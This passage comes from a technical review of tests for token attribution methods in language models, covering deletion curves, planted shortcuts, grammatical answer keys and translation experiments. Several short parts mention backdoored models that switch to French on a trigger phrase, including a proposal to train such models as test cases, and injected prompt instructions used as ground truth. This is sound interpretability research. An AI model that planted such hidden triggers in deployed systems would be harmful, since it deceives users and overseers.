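For the off-the-shelf model, rewriting keeps most texts normal, while mask symbols make nearly all of them abnormal. Deletion looks fairly harmless here, but it made 81.4% of the texts abnormal when KernelSHAP chose the tokens.

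The low numbers for the trained model are ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that training on a task makes a model resilient to corrupted text, but they also cite evidence that such training weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to notice odd text. The detector may have stopped working, in which case the low numbers don't show that the corrupted texts were normal.

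The main results below, averaged over the three editors, are the percentage of tokens the editor had to rewrite, so lower is better. AG-News is a set of news articles in four categories.

| Method | SST-2, trained | IMDb, trained | AG-News, trained | SST-2, off-the-shelf | IMDb, off-the-shelf | AG-News, off-the-shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
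| Gradient×input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the trained model, gradient norms did best on both sets of film reviews, and erasure did best on the news articles. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP were no better than random scores. Integrated gradients used only five steps along the path, which may explain its poor result.

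Differences were much smaller on the off-the-shelf model. The best method on SST-2 beat random scores by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11.5 on the trained model. On the news articles, no method consistently beat random scores. This is worrying because people mostly use general-purpose models without training them for one classification task. However, Gemma-2b is small and dates from 2024.

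On the off-the-shelf model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while deletion, mask symbols and blocked attention produced rankings that agreed poorly with one another. Which method wins a deletion test on such a model may therefore depend partly on how the researcher removed the words.

Erasure, which removes tokens, also did well on a test that rewrites them, so its success on deletion tests isn't purely a result of the method and the test both removing tokens.

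However, this test is also biased, because it rewards scores that identify useful places to edit, which may not be the places that produced the original prediction. In "a very good film", the model may rely on "good", but an editor could also reverse the prediction by changing "very" to "hardly". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor might exploit shortcuts in the classifier. They tested only classification, so the method is still unproven for free-form text.

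### When the verdicts conflict

These tests ask different questions, and each has a characteristic way of giving a misleading answer.

| Test | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does the prediction change without the top tokens? | rewards any damage, and fails when evidence is redundant |
| Sufficiency | Do the top tokens preserve the prediction by themselves? | feeds the model unnatural fragments |
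| Deletion curves | Is the whole ranking in a good order? | ignore the size of the scores |
| Soft-NS and Soft-NC | Do the scores work as probabilities for keeping or removing text? | favour high average scores |
| π-Soft | The same, with equal amounts of text | depends on how the scores are rescaled |
| Natural edits | Where can a few changes reverse the prediction? | depend on the editor |

The tests can disagree sharply about the same method. On SST-2 with Llama, Value Zeroing came first on Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion curves and last on both π-Soft measures. The curves depend only on the order of the tokens, while the soft measures also depend on how the scores are spread out. Value Zeroing concentrates its scores on a few tokens, so it can order the tokens very well and still do badly when its scores are used as probabilities. Some of the contrast may also come from changes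 between versions of the paper, because Value Zeroing does much better in the soft tests on the 70-billion-parameter model.

The ranking of gradient norms and integrated gradients also reverses between studies. On film reviews, Jantsch and colleagues found plain gradients worse than random scores and integrated gradients much better. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test of the trained Gemma model, gradient norms ranked first and integrated gradients did about as well as random scores. The two studies differ in model, target, number of integration steps and type of test, so their results don't show which difference reversed the ranking.

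When tests disagree, the intended use can sometimes determine which result to follow. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt without changing the answer needs scores with good sufficiency, measured by actually shortening prompts. Someone who wants to stop a harmful answer by removing its cause needs scores with good comprehensiveness, and should remove passages in groups in case several have the same effect. For someone who plans to reword the prompt, tests that use natural edits match that use most closely.

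## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

If researchers already know which words a model relied on, they can check whether an attribution map highlights those words, without interpreting how the model reacts to altered text. They can plant evidence that the model has to use, for example by training it on texts in which a made-up symbol determines the label. They can also take the expected answer from linguistics, such as the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject.

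Grammatical rules are an easy source of known answers because ordinary text is full of verbs and subjects. But these rules describe English, and a model may choose the right verb form for some other reason. Planting evidence usually takes extra work, but it lets researchers verify that the model uses that evidence.

### Planted shortcuts in classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tests attribution methods on text classifiers with planted shortcuts. The motivation was a real fault in BERT models trained on film reviews, which learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want an attribution map to expose this kind of shortcut, but the methods disagree. In one review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from gradient norms, the lowest from gradient×input and LIME, and a middling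 score from integrated gradients.

Their protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the maps should reveal.
2. Copy some real texts, insert special tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the shortcut. Add these texts to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a twin on the original data. The two should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
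4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly all of them right, and the twin should do no better than chance.
5. Apply each attribution method to the first model and see how highly it ranks the special tokens.

One set of tests used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, the token #0 or #1 determines the label by itself. In another, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present. In the last, both appear and their order determines the label. The shortcuts with several tokens imitate ratings like "3 out of 10", in which no single token is enough to determine the label.

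The models passed the check. BERT's accuracy on the planted texts was at least 99.7% across three datasets and three shortcuts, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. The results were very similar when the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, so the models relied on the planted tokens even when the rest of the review supported a different label.

Bastings and colleagues used two measures, precision and rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, and rank is how far down the ranking one has to go to find them all. If the planted tokens are #0 and #1, and a method ranks #0 first, "film" second and #1 third, its precision is ½ and its rank is 3.

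Bastings and colleagues report that some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Small choices could change the results a great deal, such as whether a method explained the logit or the probability, and how it combined a token's coordinates into one score. A finding about "integrated gradients" may therefore apply to only one of the eight versions they tried.

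The planted data also avoids a common problem with deletion tests, which is that deleting tokens can produce text unlike the training data. For the shortcuts with several tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so deleting one planted token produces a kind of text that the model saw in training, as the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires.

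These tests establish which tokens should rank first, but not how large their scores should be. For example, a planted token might add 8 to the logit while "awful" subtracts 2, and the model would still get every label right. The planted shortcuts are also unusually simple, so a method that finds one decisive symbol may do worse on a review in which ten mildly critical words each contribute a little.

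### Planted evidence in text generators

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and a BiLSTM on tasks with two labels. The closest equivalents for text generators plant evidence in the prompt. Sun and colleagues' false passage about Newport County is one example, and the injected instructions that ContextCite had to find are another. In both cases the answer key is a whole sentence or passage, so the tests reveal little about individual tokens. (Pramanik and colleagues' test with an irrelevant story could have gone further, but its published scores exceed the possible maximum.)

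Researchers can also plant evidence by training a model to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that continue in French when the prompt contains a trigger. It applies gradient attribution to internal features instead of prompt tokens. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

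In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. *LLM Forensics* uses this case to illustrate why high attribution isn't enough. A late-layer feature can score highly because it helps to write French, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. The gradient isn't necessarily wrong, since the logit of a French word may well depend on such a feature, but an investigator looking for what triggers the switch to French would have found a feature that acts after it.

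Researchers can use planted answers to test faithfulness metrics as well as explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations through model editing, which changes the information stored in a trained model. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. Every metric they tested often failed to beat a random baseline on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning.

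Those explanations were written in ordinary language, so the result doesn't transfer directly to token scores. But the same idea would work for deletion tests. If a model depends on a planted token, a test such as Soft-NS should score a map that highlights that token above one that highlights something else.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues used English grammar to determine the right answers in their benchmark of nearly 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a present-tense verb. A decoder-only model reads the text before the verb and chooses between the singular and plural forms, while BERT also sees the text after it. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, called attractors. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the attractor "cabinet" could lead a model to choose "is".

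An automatic parser identified the subjects. Each attribution method then explained a contrastive target, the logit of the form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. Arras and colleagues used only the sentences the model got right, 92% to 97% of the total depending on the model.

They compared the maps with the key in four ways. The invented scores below show how the measures differ.

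| The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

- **Top-two accuracy** is 1 because "keys" has one of the two highest scores.
- **Reciprocal rank** is ½ because "keys" comes second. It would be 1 for first place and ⅓ for third.
- **Relevance mass** is 1.2/4.0 = 0.30, the subject's share of all the positive scores.
- **Sign accuracy** is 0.4. This measure expects a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other word, and only "keys" and "to" comply.

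The next table shows the mean reciprocal rank. CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, while AttnLRP passes relevance back through them.

| Method | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
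| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Gradient×input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The best method differs between model families. ALTI-Logit leads by a wide margin on both GPT-2 models, as does AttnLRP on both Llama models. Gradient norms narrowly come first on BERT-base but do slightly worse than random scores on the larger Llama model. Gradient×input is about as good as random scores on GPT2-small.

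ALTI-Logit may do worse on Llama partly because of the marker that opens the text. In five example heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B, Arras and colleagues saw that ALTI-Logit gave high scores to this marker as well as to the subject. Whenever the marker outranks the subject, the subject's reciprocal rank can't exceed ½. Leaving the marker out of the ranking would show how much of the gap it explains.

The benchmark also corrected an error in an older one. Ferrando and colleagues had evaluated ALTI-Logit on similar sentences, but they counted the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. In "The guards say that the keys to the cabinet are", they would have counted "guards" as the right answer and penalized a map that correctly highlighted "keys". With those answers, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT2-small, compared with 0.81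 in the new benchmark. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their own parser also makes mistakes.

### Did the model use the subject?

A correct parse describes the sentence and may not show how the model chose the verb. The attractors provide some evidence about the model, because a model that followed the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb form. But words other than the subject can also reveal its number, such as "these" in "These keys to the cabinet" and "open" in "The keys that open the cabinet". If a model relied on "these", a faithful map would highlight it and receive a lower score.

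The benchmark's results suggest that words other than the subject also matter. The highest relevance mass for any method and model was 0.41, so most of the positive scores were on other words even in that case. On sign accuracy, gradient×input ranged from 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method did worse than random scores. Gradient norms are never negative, so they get the sign wrong for almost every word outside the subject.

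Arras and colleagues reasonably conclude that sign accuracy rests on an inadequate assumption. However, the other three measures also count only the subject as correct, though they penalise exceptions less.

High scores are nevertheless better evidence than low ones. AttnLRP contains no rules of English grammar, so if it regularly ranks the subject above a misleading noun, the information must come from the model. If a method often misses the subject, either the method is wrong or the model used another cue. Changing only "keys" to "key", and separately only "these" to "this", would help to distinguish the two explanations.

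### French homophones in speech recognition

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in a study of speech recognition, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They used the fact that most French nouns sound the same in the singular and the plural. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), *livres* sounds like *livre*, so the only clue to the plural is *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*.

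The test used 1,000 recordings in which all five models had transcribed both the clue and the ambiguous word correctly. Three of the models were versions of Whisper, an encoder-decoder model whose encoder processes the sound and whose decoder writes the text. Whisper therefore has access to *les* both in the audio and in the prefix it has already generated. The other two were encoder-only models from the wav2vec 2.0 family, which have no such prefix.

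For each layer, Mohebbi and colleagues calculated the share of the context-mixing score that went to the clue. In XLSR-53, one of the encoder-only models, this share was highest in the middle layers. A separate classifier was also especially good at telling singular from plural when given the vectors from those layers. In a copy of XLSR-53 with random weights, the share was low in every layer.

In Whisper, the written *les* received a large share, while the encoder mostly did little to combine the clue with the ambiguous word. Value Zeroing and the length of the weighted value vectors showed largely the same pattern. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed much less.

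Mohebbi and colleagues then silenced *les* in the recording, and Whisper's confidence in *livres* hardly changed. When they left the recording intact and replaced the written *les* with an "unknown" symbol, its confidence fell sharply. For the encoder-only models, silencing the spoken clue alone caused a large drop.

Grammar is enough to identify *les* as the clue, but not to determine whether a model gets it from the sound or from the prefix. An answer key that named only the spoken word would have been wrong for Whisper. The experiments show which source the model uses, and Value Zeroing's scores match their results. This match is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a match with grammar alone.

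The evidence supports the broad pattern more than individual scores, because the drops are averages over many sentences and several models. It also covers only direct influence. Whisper presumably wrote *les* because *les* was in the recording, and the word stays in the prefix when the recording is silenced. Mohebbi and colleagues also note that each ambiguous word has a single clue, so the study can't show how the methods handle several clues that agree or conflict.

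### Word alignment as an answer key

For translation models, researchers often use word alignments as the right answer. Annotators link each word of a translation to the source word or words it corresponds to, and a good attribution map is supposed to give those source words the highest scores. The German-to-English error rates in ALTI-Logit's original evaluation came from this kind of comparison.

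Alignment can't explain why the Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" mistakenly uses *zijn* ("his") for "her". An annotator would link *zijn* to "her", so a map that ranked "her" first among the English words would get a perfect score. But the mistake seems to depend partly on *leraar*, a masculine noun in the generated prefix, and alignment links Dutch words only to English ones.

Faithfulness and plausibility can also diverge in practice. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that attention weights in translation models fail to align words but largely explain the models' predictions. Agreement with alignments therefore measures plausibility, though it can still be a useful goal for someone who wants software to align bilingual texts.

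### Teaching a student translator

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to avoid human answer keys by measuring whether attribution maps help another model. They took maps from a trained "teacher" translation model and supplied them to a "student" of the same size or smaller, which they trained from scratch. They reasoned that if a map captures how the teacher connects input and output, it should help the student produce the right translation.

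They used 220,000 sentence pairs each for translation from German, French and Arabic into English, and computed the maps with Inseq. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the student's query-key scores by it before the softmax. Adding the map to the scores, averaging the two, or replacing the scores with the map generally worked less well.

In the main experiment, the maps explained the human reference translation, which was also the student's target. In a second experiment, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues present as a test of faithfulness, the teacher's own translation replaced the reference for both. The table shows the gains with multiplication for Marian-MT, the smaller of two teachers. Gains are in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with the intended one. "Gradient × activation" here uses the output vectors of the encoder's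 last layer.

| Method | German, reference | French, reference | Arabic, reference | German, teacher's output | French, teacher's output | Arabic, teacher's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20.0 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| Value Zeroing | 19.9 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| Gradient × activation | 11.8 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.6 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 13.0 |
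| Gradient norm | 8.0 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Gradient×input | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Attention and Value Zeroing helped most in every column. The gains were large, given that the student without maps scored only about 26 on German and 27 on French in the main experiment. With mBART, a larger multilingual teacher, Value Zeroing improved the German score by 25.3, compared with 12.9 for attention. mBART's attention put most of its weight on the last source token, so using its attention maps by addition, averaging or replacement made the German translations slightly worse.

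The size of the gains is also suspicious, because the student receives the maps when it translates the test sentences, and those maps come from the translations it is supposed to produce. A good map shows which source words correspond to the first, second and third words of the answer before the student has generated anything. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods. They also suggest that injecting the maps into the encoder makes information about the future translation available to the whole sequence.

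Switching to the teacher's output solves only part of the problem. The maps then explain words the teacher chose, but they still contain information about the answer the student is graded on.

As a check, Nourbakhsh and colleagues supplied random maps, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which lowered it by 3 to 4, so the gains depend on what the maps contain. But neither control contains information about the particular sentence, so the comparison can't show whether the useful content concerns the teacher's computation or just the answer. Maps from a word-alignment tool given both texts but not the teacher would be a better control. If those maps helped as much as Value Zeroing's, the test would be measuring how well a map aligns words.

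The place where the maps enter the student also affects the ranking. Using them in cross-attention, which connects the translation to the source, usually lowered BLEU, even though it seems the natural place for them. On French with multiplication, integrated gradients gained 4.7 points there and attention lost 7.2, whereas attention had gained far more in the encoder. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student sometimes departs from the expected translation, after which the fixed map no longer fits. Whatever the reason, a map's faithfulness to the teacher can't depend on which part of the student receives it.

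Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct the teacher's attribution maps from the source and target texts. For each target word, they compared the three source tokens the Attributor scored highest with the top three in the real map. The student's BLEU scores tended to be higher for attribution methods with more overlap. The correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, but each was calculated from only eight methods.

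In their interpretation, the student benefits from what it can imitate, which is a reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of faithfulness. The maps that help most follow regular patterns that another transformer can learn to predict from the two texts. A teacher might also have an odd dependence, such as choosing a pronoun because of a masculine noun it has just generated. A faithful map would record this dependence, which might be hard to predict and no help to a student. But it could be the most useful part of the map for someone investigating the teacher's errors.

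### Maps made without the model

One simple way to judge these tests is to ask whether a tool that never ran the model could pass them. The parser that produced the answer key for the agreement benchmark would get a perfect score on it. An alignment tool could do well on word alignment, and probably at teaching the student. Even in the planted-shortcut test, a text search for #0 would find every planted token.

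The tests differ in how well researchers can establish that the model used the expected evidence.

| Test | Evidence that the model used the known answer | What a high score mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcuts | accuracy near 100%, compared with 50% for the twin | faithfulness, for the top-ranked tokens |
| French homophones | confidence drops when the right clue disappears | faithfulness, for the broad pattern |
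| Subject-verb agreement | correct verbs despite misleading nouns | plausibility, with indirect support for faithfulness |
| Word alignment | none | plausibility |
| Student translator | none that separates the teacher from the answer | usefulness |

Planted evidence can also reveal whether an attribution method's scores depend on the model. Researchers can give the same text to a model that uses the shortcut and a comparable model that doesn't. A text search would highlight #0 both times, while a faithful method should give it a high score for the first model and a low one for the second. Ideally, the second model's training data would also contain #0, with labels that don't depend on it, because a model may behave strangely when given a symbol that wasn't in its training data.

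The same design would work for text generators. Researchers could train one copy of a model to switch to French after a trigger phrase, and train another on the phrase equally often but with English continuations. The attribution target would be the logit of the first French word minus that of the first English one. A method would pass if it ranked the trigger highly for the first copy and not for the second. Researchers could also add a second trigger with the same effect and include both in some prompts, to test whether the method identifies redundant causes.
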